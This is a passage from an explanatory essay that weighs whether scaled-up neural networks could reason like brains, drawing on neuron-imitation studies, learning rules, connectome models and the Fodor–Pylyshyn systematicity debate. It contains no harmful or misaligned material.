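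The text helps because every new token (a word or part of a word) goes back in at the bottom layer. A result that has reached the top of the network can therefore pass through all the layers again. With 96 layers, a model needs to write 1,250 tokens, or a little under a thousand words, to go through 120,000 layers in sequence. (This equates one layer with one neural step, so it is no more reliable than premise 4.)

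In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how much a transformer gains from writing different numbers of tokens. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can compose any list of permutations. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. These are again results about what some setting of the weights could do.

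Together with step 2, this almost settles step 3 in principle. If a computer can simulate a brain, and a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can compute anything a computer can, then some transformer can simulate a brain. The remaining question is how long the chain of thought would have to be.

### Simulating a brain in text

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) estimates the length of a single step of reasoning in the brain at billions of tokens. If a step is one round of neural firing, twenty minutes of thought would come to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens, even at a billion tokens per step. Generating them at 100 tokens a second would take about 38,000 years.

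The estimate assumes that the model simulates the brain neuron by neuron, with some fraction of the connections active. It also assumes a generic method of simulation, which treats the transformer as a Turing machine that writes out one elementary operation after another. The appendix that the paper cites for the figure contains no calculation of it. One way to arrive at the figure is to assume that 5% of roughly 80 billion neurons are active and that the model writes one token for each, which gives 4 billion tokens.

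This method is very inefficient. GPT-3 uses about 350 billion FLOP per token, so a billion tokens take 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Updating 100 trillion simple connections once, at two FLOP each, takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a millionth as much. Most of the estimate therefore comes from using a large network to do the work of a single gate.

A model that only has to match the pupil's performance at long division doesn't need to simulate her neurons. It can just write the same few digits that she does. The appendix to *The Dragon Hatchling* sets a similar standard, under which two systems reason in the same way if they give nearly the same distribution of answers within a similar number of steps, whatever happens inside them. By that standard, billions of tokens is only what one bad method requires, and a better one could require far fewer.

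Kosowski and colleagues make a stronger argument about what the network retains from one step to the next. Each GPT-3 token is one of about 50,000 possibilities, so it carries at most 16 bits. Later passes can also use earlier activations, but each layer has access only to what the layer below it computed, so only the token carries information from the top of the network back to the bottom. In a brain, the state of billions of neurons carries over. If human reasoning relies heavily on that hidden state, a chain of thought might have to be very long to compensate.

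Some human reasoning clearly depends little on anything that can't be written down. A pupil doing long division can stop after the second digit and finish the next day from what is on the page. It is harder to tell with a mathematician who has an idea after being stuck for a week, because nobody knows how much of what she needed could have been written down.

Even if written text were too narrow a channel, that would limit only networks that rely on it. The Dragon Hatchling, a language model that Kosowski and colleagues designed to resemble a brain more closely, keeps its working memory in connections that strengthen and weaken as it processes text. It carries forward about as many numbers as it has weights. In their tests, it performed about as well as GPT-2-type transformers on language and translation tasks, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights. Models of this size are too small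 to show much about human reasoning, but they show that a trainable network can carry forward far more than one token at a time.

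## What artificial neurons and their training leave out

Many neuroscientists object to step 3, arguing that a real neuron does much more than add up its inputs. This objection doesn't defeat Sutskever's ten-layer argument if a reasonably small group of artificial neurons can imitate a real one. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many artificial neurons that takes, and on whether real neurons perform any operation that no number of artificial ones can imitate.

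### Imitating one neuron

A biological neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. Two inputs on the same branch can change each other's effect before either reaches the cell body. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs without regard to where they arrive.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They sent the simulated neuron random patterns of pulses, recorded when it fired, and trained the networks to predict its firing millisecond by millisecond. They scored each network by the probability that it rated a millisecond in which the neuron fired higher than one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction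 scores 1.

An earlier version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* starts with a much simpler simulated neuron, which sums 100 inputs, leaks charge and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden neuron, given the last 80 milliseconds of input, scored 0.997. The rat neuron was far harder to reproduce. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, and a good fit (0.991) required a network with seven layers of 128 units and access to past inputs. The version published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers.

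Most of this complexity comes from NMDA receptors, a type of molecule that picks up chemical signals at a synapse. An NMDA receptor lets much current through only if the voltage around it is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on whether nearby inputs are active, and because the current lasts for tens of milliseconds, inputs don't have to arrive together to affect each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell just as well.

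### How much larger the network gets

The simulated rat neuron has 1,278 input channels, so an artificial neuron with the same inputs has 1,278 weights. The seven-layer network that imitates it has about 10 million, or 7,800 times as many. Multiplying the 100 trillion weights in Sutskever's worst case by 7,800 gives 7.8 × 10¹⁷ weights, which would take up about 1.6 million terabytes instead of 200.

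Beniaguev and colleagues called their figure an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller network that could do the job. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found much smaller networks that could. They gave their artificial neuron internal memories that fade at different speeds, and a small network that combines the inputs with those memories. It passed the same score on the same simulated cell with about 53,000 weights. A version that first sums neighbouring inputs, as a stretch of dendrite might, needed about 8,000. They also tried an LSTM, a standard network that carries information from one moment to the next.

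| Imitation of the rat neuron | Weights | Compared with one artificial neuron | Storage if every neuron in the brain needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spieler and colleagues, with branches | 8,000 | 6 times | 1,250 terabytes |
| Spieler and colleagues, without branches | 53,000 | 41 times | 8,300 terabytes |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 208 times | 42,000 terabytes |
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 10 million | 7,800 times | 1.6 million terabytes |

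Most of the original factor of 7,800 therefore came from the imitating network's design, which was badly suited to the task. A better design reduces the factor to about six.

The storage could shrink further. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that, on their account, a cell learns only at its synapses, which correspond to the first layer of the network imitating it. The deeper layers describe fixed properties of the cell, so cells of the same type could share them. A thousand types with 10 million weights each would add 10 billion weights, a ten-thousandth of 100 trillion. Sharing doesn't reduce the computation, because each cell still has to run its own copy. If each round of firing needed eight layers, ten layers would become eighty, fewer than GPT-3 has.

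These figures may be too favourable, because the score is lenient. If a neuron fires once a second, a predictor with false alarms in only 1% of the 999 silent milliseconds produces about ten false spikes for every real one, and it can still score close to 1. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a neuron from the hippocampus whose dendrites produced brief spikes of their own. These spikes caused small jolts in the cell body and strongly influenced when the cell fired, but a score of this type could not distinguish predictions that took the jolts into account from predictions that ignored them.

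Kim and colleagues also found that units without memory predicted 96% of the variation in the cell's voltage but largely missed the jolts. Units with an internal state did more than twice as well on them. A unit without memory stays on for as long as its input does, so it can't respond briefly to a steady input. A network can do this if it also has access to recent inputs. For instance, ReLU(input now − input a millisecond ago) is positive when an input begins and then returns to zero. So the jolts make the cell harder to imitate accurately, but an artificial network can still produce them.

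### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from the dendrites of neurons in slices of human brain tissue. They found a kind of spike that is largest when the stimulus is just strong enough to trigger it and gets weaker as the stimulus gets stronger. A dendrite that behaves like this can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which a single artificial neuron can't. XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

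Suppose an artificial neuron with weights a and b fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. To compute exclusive or, it must not fire when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b both exceed t. But then a + b exceeds t too, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

Three artificial neurons can compute XOR. Two of them compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), and the third subtracts twice the second result from the first. With one input on, this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on it gives 2 − 2 = 0. Engineers have also built a single electronic neuron that computes XOR, described in *Single organic electrochemical neuron capable of anticoincidence detection*. For step 3, XOR therefore triples the number of units but requires no operation that artificial networks lack.

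How often people's brains use this ability is unclear. Li, Sun and Zang (2026) point out in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* that Gidon et al. recorded the unusual spikes in real tissue but demonstrated XOR in a computer model based on those recordings. In Li and colleagues' new simulations of three differently shaped human neurons, XOR worked in all three when the pulses arrived at scattered times and broke down when they arrived together. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers behind the original recordings, said in an ECN Berlin news item that information was missing on how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

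### Does the extra complexity do anything?

Human neurons may be harder to imitate than the rat neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues studied. *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), a Hebrew University press release, describes a study that trained the same kind of artificial network to imitate different neurons and treated worse imitation as a sign of greater computing power. The press release reports that human neurons were more complex than those of "other mammals", but the study compared only human and rat neurons, using digital models of 12 of each, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. An earlier version of the study, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the NMDA receptors.

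How hard a device is to imitate is a poor measure of its computing power, though. A device that gives each input its own fixed, randomly chosen answer is extremely hard to imitate but computes nothing useful. The difficulty also depends on which model does the imitating, as Spieler and colleagues showed with a model of 8,000 weights.

There is also evidence that neurons behave quite simply in practice. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) used simultaneous recordings of many neurons to test how well a single artificial neuron could explain the activity of each one. For each cell, he chose the other cells that best predicted it as inputs and gave each a weight. In the mouse hippocampus, a typical cell needed 214 inputs, which explained over 90% of its variability. In the mouse visual cortex, 108 inputs explained 91%, and in a roundworm, five inputs explained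 62%. If the cells had mainly been computing XOR, this method would have explained almost nothing.

Lynn chose the inputs by their activity, because the recordings didn't show which cells were connected. One cell might predict another well only because both receive the same signals. The hippocampal data also came in 30-millisecond slices, too coarse to show the brief events that Kim and colleagues studied. Lynn's result therefore doesn't show that one artificial neuron can replace one real one, but it does make it less likely that every cell constantly uses everything its dendrites can do, an assumption behind the largest figures in the table.

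### Timing, chemicals and glial cells

An activation corresponds to a firing rate, so it leaves out exactly when each pulse occurs. Some tasks depend on that timing. For example, people locate a sound partly from a difference of less than a millisecond between when it reaches each ear. A network can represent timing by dividing time into slices and using a separate number for each. At one number per millisecond, a second of activity takes 1,000 numbers per neuron, which requires much more computation but no new operation.

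Coarser time slices are sometimes enough. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that activity in networks trained only to recognise speech predicted the firing of neurons in squirrel monkeys, in slices as short as 20 milliseconds. At some recording sites, it accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in firing.

Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread through a brain region and change how its neurons respond, so the same circuit can behave differently when an animal is hungry or frightened. One simple effect is to multiply a neuron's response s by some level m. Artificial neurons add their inputs instead of multiplying them together, but m × s equals ((m + s)/2)² − ((m − s)/2)². If m and s lie between 0 and 1, ten ReLU neurons are enough to approximate each square, so twenty can approximate the product. Transformers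 don't need the extra neurons because they already multiply activations by one another to compute how much each word contributes.

Other chemical effects are slower. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers described several in a 2015 blog post, including a chain of reactions in which a signal switches on a gene and the neuron builds a new protein. He argued that estimates of the brain's complexity that ignore such processes are only lower bounds. That is a fair warning about copying a brain, but it matters less for a single train of thought, since a protein that takes hours to build can't affect a sum that takes ten seconds. The protein can affect what the neuron learns and how it responds the next day.

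The brain also contains roughly as many glial cells as neurons. Some glial cells influence behaviour, though researchers long regarded them mainly as support. Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. Calcium built up in the glial cells with each failed attempt, and the fish eventually stopped trying. When the researchers disabled these cells, the fish kept swimming. A network that represented only the fish's neurons would leave out this mechanism, but an artificial unit whose value rises by one with each failure and slowly decays could do the same job.

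A large enough artificial network with a memory can approximate every operation these omissions involve. Someone could still discover an operation it can't approximate, since nobody has a complete list of what neurons and glia do.

### How backpropagation works, and why brains may not use it

Learning raises a different problem, which belongs to step 4. Suppose a hidden neuron with an activation of 1 feeds an output neuron through a weight of 2. The output is 2 and should have been 1, so the error is 1. If the hidden activation rose by 0.01, the output would rise by 0.02, so backpropagation assigns the hidden neuron an error of 1 × 2 = 2. If a hidden neuron feeds several others, backpropagation adds up the errors passed back from each. It then repeats the calculation for each earlier layer.

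Three features of this procedure seem hard for neurons. First, the calculation uses the weight of 2, which in a brain would be the strength of a synapse on another cell. Since axons carry pulses in one direction, the hidden neuron would need a return route with a synapse of exactly the same strength. Second, the network has to compute its answer and store all the activations in one phase, then send errors back in another. Third, each neuron needs its own error, calculated from a result that may be many layers away. The brain's widespread teaching signals, such as dopamine, carry much the same message to a great many cells. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton wrote that there was no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error signals back in this way.

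The first problem is less serious than it looked. Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, replaced the matching return weights with fixed random ones, and their networks still learned. This method, called feedback alignment, works because the forward weights gradually adapt until the random return signals change the weights in roughly the direction backpropagation would. But it has not scaled well. In tests by Bartunov and colleagues (2018), feedback alignment and related methods did far worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition benchmark.

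Dendrites may help with the other two. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) reviews models in which different parts of a neuron handle different signals. In some of them, one part of the dendrite represents the error explicitly, so a synapse can learn from signals available inside its own cell. If that is right, some of the complexity of real neurons exists to help them learn. A network that uses backpropagation gets its errors another way, so it would not need to copy that complexity.

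Predictive coding is another substitute for backpropagation. Each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and some neurons signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The network adjusts its activity to make these differences as small as possible, and then each synapse changes using only the activity on either side of it. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) showed that these changes can closely approximate those made by backpropagation.

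The brain need not learn the way backpropagation does, and the difference may be an advantage. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing. If a single hidden neuron links the sight to both expectations, every weight is 1, and the learning step is 0.2, backpropagation reduces both weights on the path to the sound to 0.8. The expected sound falls to 0.64, but the expected smell also falls, to 0.8, even though the salmon smell as strong as ever. The bear would have to relearn to expect the smell on later visits.

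Under what Song and colleagues call prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first settles on the activity that best fits the sight, the silence and the smell together, which here is two thirds. Then the weight from the sight to the hidden neuron drops to 0.93, the weight to the sound drops to 0.91, and the weight to the smell rises to 1.04 to compensate. After three such steps, the expected sound is down to 0.63, about the level backpropagation reached in one step, while the expected smell is still 0.94. In their experiments, the method outperformed backpropagation in situations animals often face, such as learning from one example at a time. On ordinary chips, however, settling takes many rounds of calculation for each example.

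Hinton has suggested that artificial networks may be better than brains at learning large amounts of knowledge. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that language models, with at most about a trillion weights, know far more than any one person, whose brain has 100 trillion connections. He said the models perhaps have a much better learning algorithm than people do.

His comparison does suggest that backpropagation stores more knowledge in each connection. But a brain has many connections relative to its experience, while a language model has few relative to its training data. Someone who lives to 70 has about 45,000 connections for every second of life, whereas GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, has about 0.6 weights per token. A learning rule that suits a language model could work less well in a brain, and people do learn language from far less text.

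Step 4 requires only a learning rule that works, which need not be the brain's. But the more backpropagation differs from the brain's learning rule, the less the brain's success at learning to reason is evidence that backpropagation will succeed too.

### Learning without forgetting

The bear's lost smell is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned before. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this by training a network on sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 4, until it got them all right, and then training it on sums that involve adding two. It soon got almost all of the first set wrong. Both sets relied on the same weights, and nothing in the second round of training penalised errors on the first set.

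People forget too, but a child who learns the two times table doesn't lose the ability to add one. An influential explanation is that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can learn them gradually, mixed with older ones. Developers usually update language models in a similar way, by mixing old examples into the new training data. This works, but it is slow and expensive. Between updates, a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. The model can use new information in its input, or in notes it saves and reads later, but it hasn't learned that information in the sense of step 4.

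Methods for continually updating a model's weights have improved. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught language models new facts and then retested them on general-knowledge questions. Updating all the weights reduced the models' scores on those questions by 89%. Updating only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts reduced them by 11%, and the models learned just as much. This is a large improvement, but the material was limited to simple facts. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) still listed lifelong learning without catastrophic forgetting among four critical challenges for brain-inspired AI.

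Forgetting is more a limit on how a network can learn than on whether it can reason. A model that learned to reason in one long training run and never changed again would still satisfy the conclusion of the argument from the brain. But it would be a poor substitute for a person in a job that takes months to learn, unless keeping notes could serve the same purpose as changing its connections.

### Simple units on real wiring

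Researchers can test the artificial neuron more directly by taking the wiring diagram of a real nervous system and replacing each cell with a simple unit. If the detail inside cells is essential, the model should fail even when the connections are right.

The best results so far come from the fruit fly. Lappalainen and colleagues' *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) models 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. The wiring diagram supplied the connections but not their strengths or how quickly each cell responds, so the researchers found 734 such values by training the network to detect motion in videos. The training used no recordings of neurons, yet the activity of the network's units agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The network also reproduced the preferences of particular cells for movement in particular directions.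 The researchers trained it with backpropagation, which may not be how flies learn.

Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled most of the fly's central brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Their model neurons were the same simple kind that Beniaguev and colleagues could imitate with one hidden neuron. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two cells, and used the likely neurotransmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond, including those that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. Experiments on live flies confirmed many of the predictions.

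The fly model has no neuromodulators or direct electrical connections between cells, and it doesn't learn. Every neuron has the same properties and stays silent until something activates it. So the model can represent a fly that tastes sugar, but not the difference between a hungry fly and a full one. Its success is also limited to short, reflex-like behaviour, where the path from sense to muscle may largely determine what the fly does.

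The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring diagram can leave out. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons influence others by releasing chemicals that travel outside the synapses. A model could include these signals, but researchers would first have to measure them.

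No comparable test exists for a mammal. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation modelled the neurons in detail, including their dendrites, so the main obstacle at that size is now data rather than computing power. The most detailed map of mouse cortex published that year covered about a cubic millimetre, so the team had to estimate most of the connections. A model with estimated connections can't show whether simple units with the real connections would have been enough.

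## Whether reasoning needs symbols and rules

An older objection, independent of the details of neurons, is that thinking requires symbols and processes that work on their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this argument in 1988 in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. In their view, a network whose units only excite and inhibit one another has neither the symbols nor the processes.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

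The argument runs:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The explanation is that thoughts consist of symbols with parts. The two thoughts share the same parts, and mental processes respond to how those parts fit together.
3. A network either has such symbols or lacks them.
4. If it lacks them, it can't explain why thought is systematic.
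5. If it has them, it is only the machinery on which a symbol system runs, and the symbols do the explaining.
6. So networks offer no new theory of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate unsystematic knowledge by imagining someone who learns a language from a huge phrase book. She could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Inference is systematic too. Anyone who can work out that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also work it out from the same sentence with a third name added.

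Symbols explain why people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", because one rule covers many cases. For example, a rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works whatever sentences stand in for P and Q. In the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a node that represents "A and B" excites another that represents "A". The first node has no parts, even though its label does. A designer could therefore include a node for "John loves Mary" and leave out the one for "Mary loves John". She could also include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that guarantees that a system able to represent one can represent the other.

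*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin 2009) presents premises 4 and 5 as a dilemma for anyone who wants networks to replace symbols. Only premise 4 threatens the scaling hypothesis. A network without symbols might reason well about cases like those in its training data but fail when familiar parts appear in a new arrangement, and more data would fix these failures only one at a time. Premise 5 doesn't threaten the hypothesis, because a network that implements a symbol system can still reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to such networks, which are clearly possible, since artificial neurons can act as logic gates. The remaining question, which concerns step 4, is whether training will produce such a network if nobody designs it.

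Fodor and Pylyshyn also claimed that networks can't have expandable memory. A Turing machine can use more tape without changing how it works, but adding units to a network changes its connections. However, a language model can expand its memory without changing its weights by writing a chain of thought, up to some maximum length. The text also contains literal symbols, since the written sentence "John loves Mary" has "John" as a part. This doesn't establish whether the network processes those symbols according to their structure.

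### John, Mary and four numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked distributed representations, which represent each thing as a pattern across many units, with each unit helping to represent many things. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* described a way to give such patterns parts, using one pattern for each thing and another for each role a thing can fill.

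Suppose a network represents John as (2, 1) and Mary as (1, 3), where each number is a unit's activation. Adding the two patterns gives (3, 4) whoever loves whom, so the network also needs patterns for the roles. Let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved be (1, −1). Activations can be negative here because these units don't use ReLU. To bind John to the role of lover, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the lover's numbers, which gives (2, 2, 1, 1). It does the same for Mary and the role of loved, then adds the results.

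| Thought | Lover | Loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
| Mary loves John | (1, 1, 3, 3) | (2, −2, 1, −1) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The same four units represent both thoughts, with different activations. To find the lover in (3, 1, 4, −2), the network multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover's pattern and adds the results. The first pair gives 3 + 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 − 2 = 2. Halving these gives (2, 1), which is John. The loved pattern gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is Mary. Any other names would work too, so a network that represents the first thought this way can represent the second without learning anything more.

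The method recovers each filler exactly only if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Patterns of two numbers allow only two such roles, and with more roles the fillers mix together when recovered. Each level of nesting one thought inside another also multiplies how many numbers are needed. If names take 1,000 numbers and roles take 10, five levels take 100 million. But people have trouble with nesting too, as in the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

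Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that (3, 1, 4, −2) doesn't contain John's pattern in the way that the written sentence contains "John", so John's pattern isn't there to cause anything. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still argued that Smolensky's solution didn't work. The objection may matter for a theory of the mind, but it matters less for whether a network can reason, because a few multiplications and additions recover John's pattern and the network can then act on it.

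The demand for guaranteed systematicity is harder to meet, since nothing forces a network to use Smolensky's method. But symbols alone don't guarantee it either, because a programmer can write a grammar that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Something else has to favour systematicity, and in a network that would have to be training.

### "Jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether training does this. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and trained networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, means turning left and then jumping, and "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times over. They tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then in common use, which read a command one word at a time.

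| Test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen new commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| New combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but showed other verbs in combinations such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and they almost always failed. The "turn left" test had the same design, but the action of turning left also occurred in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen how it combines with other actions. Even then, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

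Adding examples raised the score gradually. With eight different combinations containing "jump" in the training data, the score on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Someone who understood "twice" wouldn't need dozens of examples of jumping, so this gradual improvement is roughly what one would expect from premise 4.

The test was somewhat unfair, because nothing in the original training data showed that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledged this, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up study, which rearranged familiar words, found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks didn't learn compositionally. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made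 unsystematic errors.

### A stream of changing tasks

Lake and Baroni (2023) compared a neural network with people in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They showed 25 people 14 instructions in made-up words, each paired with a row of coloured circles. Some words stood for a colour and others for an operation on colours, such as repetition. The participants then had to work out the circles for ten new instructions. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

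The network was a standard transformer with no added components for handling symbols. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. Memorising what a word meant in one task didn't help in the next, so the network had to learn how to work out meanings from the examples in its input and combine them. They then fixed the weights and gave it the task that people had done. It answered correctly 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% on the longer answers.

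The network matches people partly because Lake and Baroni sometimes used typical human mistakes as the correct answers during training, at about the rate people made them. They also reported the most systematic of ten training runs. When that network gave its single best answer to each question, it got all of them right, so its lower score in the comparison with people doesn't reflect an inability to apply the rules.

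The same approach reduced errors on SCAN's "jump" test to under 1%. Lake and Baroni swapped word meanings during training, which indirectly shows a network which words behave alike. The earlier networks had no way to learn this. The new benchmark tests involved new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

This partly supplies the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Training on changing tasks favours systematic networks because unsystematic ones keep making errors. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect in another small network, which learned from a range of tasks and could then handle combinations of colours and animals that were not in its examples. Ordinary text may favour the same skill, since documents constantly introduce new names and terms and use them in new sentences.

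### Recombination in larger models

Zhou and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that an OpenAI code model got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including longer sequences, after seeing only 14 examples. The model needed a prompt that showed it how to split a command into simpler ones, and it got only 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The verb "jump" had also presumably appeared many times in its training text, which gave it an advantage over the earlier networks.

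Scale may also help networks generalize beyond their training examples. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that even standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar components as data and network size increased. The training data had to cover enough of the possible combinations, but not all of them. This is evidence against the idea that data can only fill gaps one at a time.

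Some gaps have survived in very large models. Berglund and colleagues, who named the "reversal curse" in 2023, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This isn't a failure of systematicity in the sense of premise 1, because GPT-4 could represent both statements and could use either one if it appeared in the prompt. But it resembles the gaps in inference that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds don't have. (People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction, such as the letter after J rather than the letter before K.)

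### What would count as having symbols

Correct answers alone don't show that a network has symbols, since it might have seen enough similar cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition suggests looking inside for three things:

- **Reusable parts.** The network represents John in much the same way whether he loves or is loved.
- **Roles that make a difference.** Changing only the part of the activity that encodes who fills which role changes the answer accordingly.
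- **General operations.** The same internal process works on any filler, including words it has never met in that role.

A network that met all three conditions would have symbols in the sense that matters for reasoning, even if it stored them as overlapping patterns. Fodor would have insisted that the parts be literally present as well.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a similar mechanism in language models. When given sentences about which person lived where, the models attached matching patterns, which work like labels, to a person and the corresponding place. When the researchers swapped these labels inside the model, it answered as if the people had swapped homes. The method is simpler than Smolensky's, since the model adds a label instead of multiplying patterns, but it meets the condition about roles.

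In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and colleagues studied general operations by giving models sequences with an abstract pattern, such as "dax wug dax", followed by the start of a new one, "blick fep". The right continuation is "blick", because the first and third words match in the pattern. The researchers traced the answer through three sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Heads in early layers convert each word into a variable, roughly "first item" or "second item". Heads in middle layers predict which variable comes next, and heads in later layers look up the word that belongs to it. The researchers also intervened on these heads and showed that their activity influences the answer.

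The models learned these mechanisms in training, which is evidence that training can produce something like a symbol system, a possibility that premise 5 allows for. But the tasks were very simple, and a model that uses variables to complete a three-word pattern could still rely on surface resemblance when it writes a long proof.

### The case for hybrid systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks need explicit machinery for symbols. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he gives the example of a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so when the network receives 1111, it tends to output 1110. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, and because the last input digit is always 0, the weights attached to it never change. What the network learns about copying the other digits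 doesn't carry over to the last one.

A transformer avoids this problem by using the same weights at every position. Marcus argues more broadly that a rule such as "copy the input" applies to every value, while a network learns from a limited sample and may fail outside it. He therefore favours hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, in which networks handle perception and learning and a symbolic program handles operations that must always be right. An ordinary multiplication program, for example, doesn't become less reliable when the numbers get longer.

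One reply is that AI systems are already hybrids. A language model can write a program and run it with a code interpreter, or write a formal proof and send it to a proof checker, which accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. In 2025 Marcus described models that use code interpreters as an accidental vindication of neurosymbolic AI. Defenders of scaling can answer that the network learned to use the tool and that people also rely on calculators. Such tools are not always necessary, either. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems relied on formal proofs to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a year later its model reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language.

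A code interpreter also leaves much of the reasoning to the network. In the problem about seven-seat taxis, the interpreter can do the division, but the model has to set up the calculation and round up the result. So a hybrid makes step 4 easier without removing it. Training no longer has to produce a network that does perfect arithmetic, but it still has to produce one that can turn a problem into the right calculation.

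## Whether training can find reasoning

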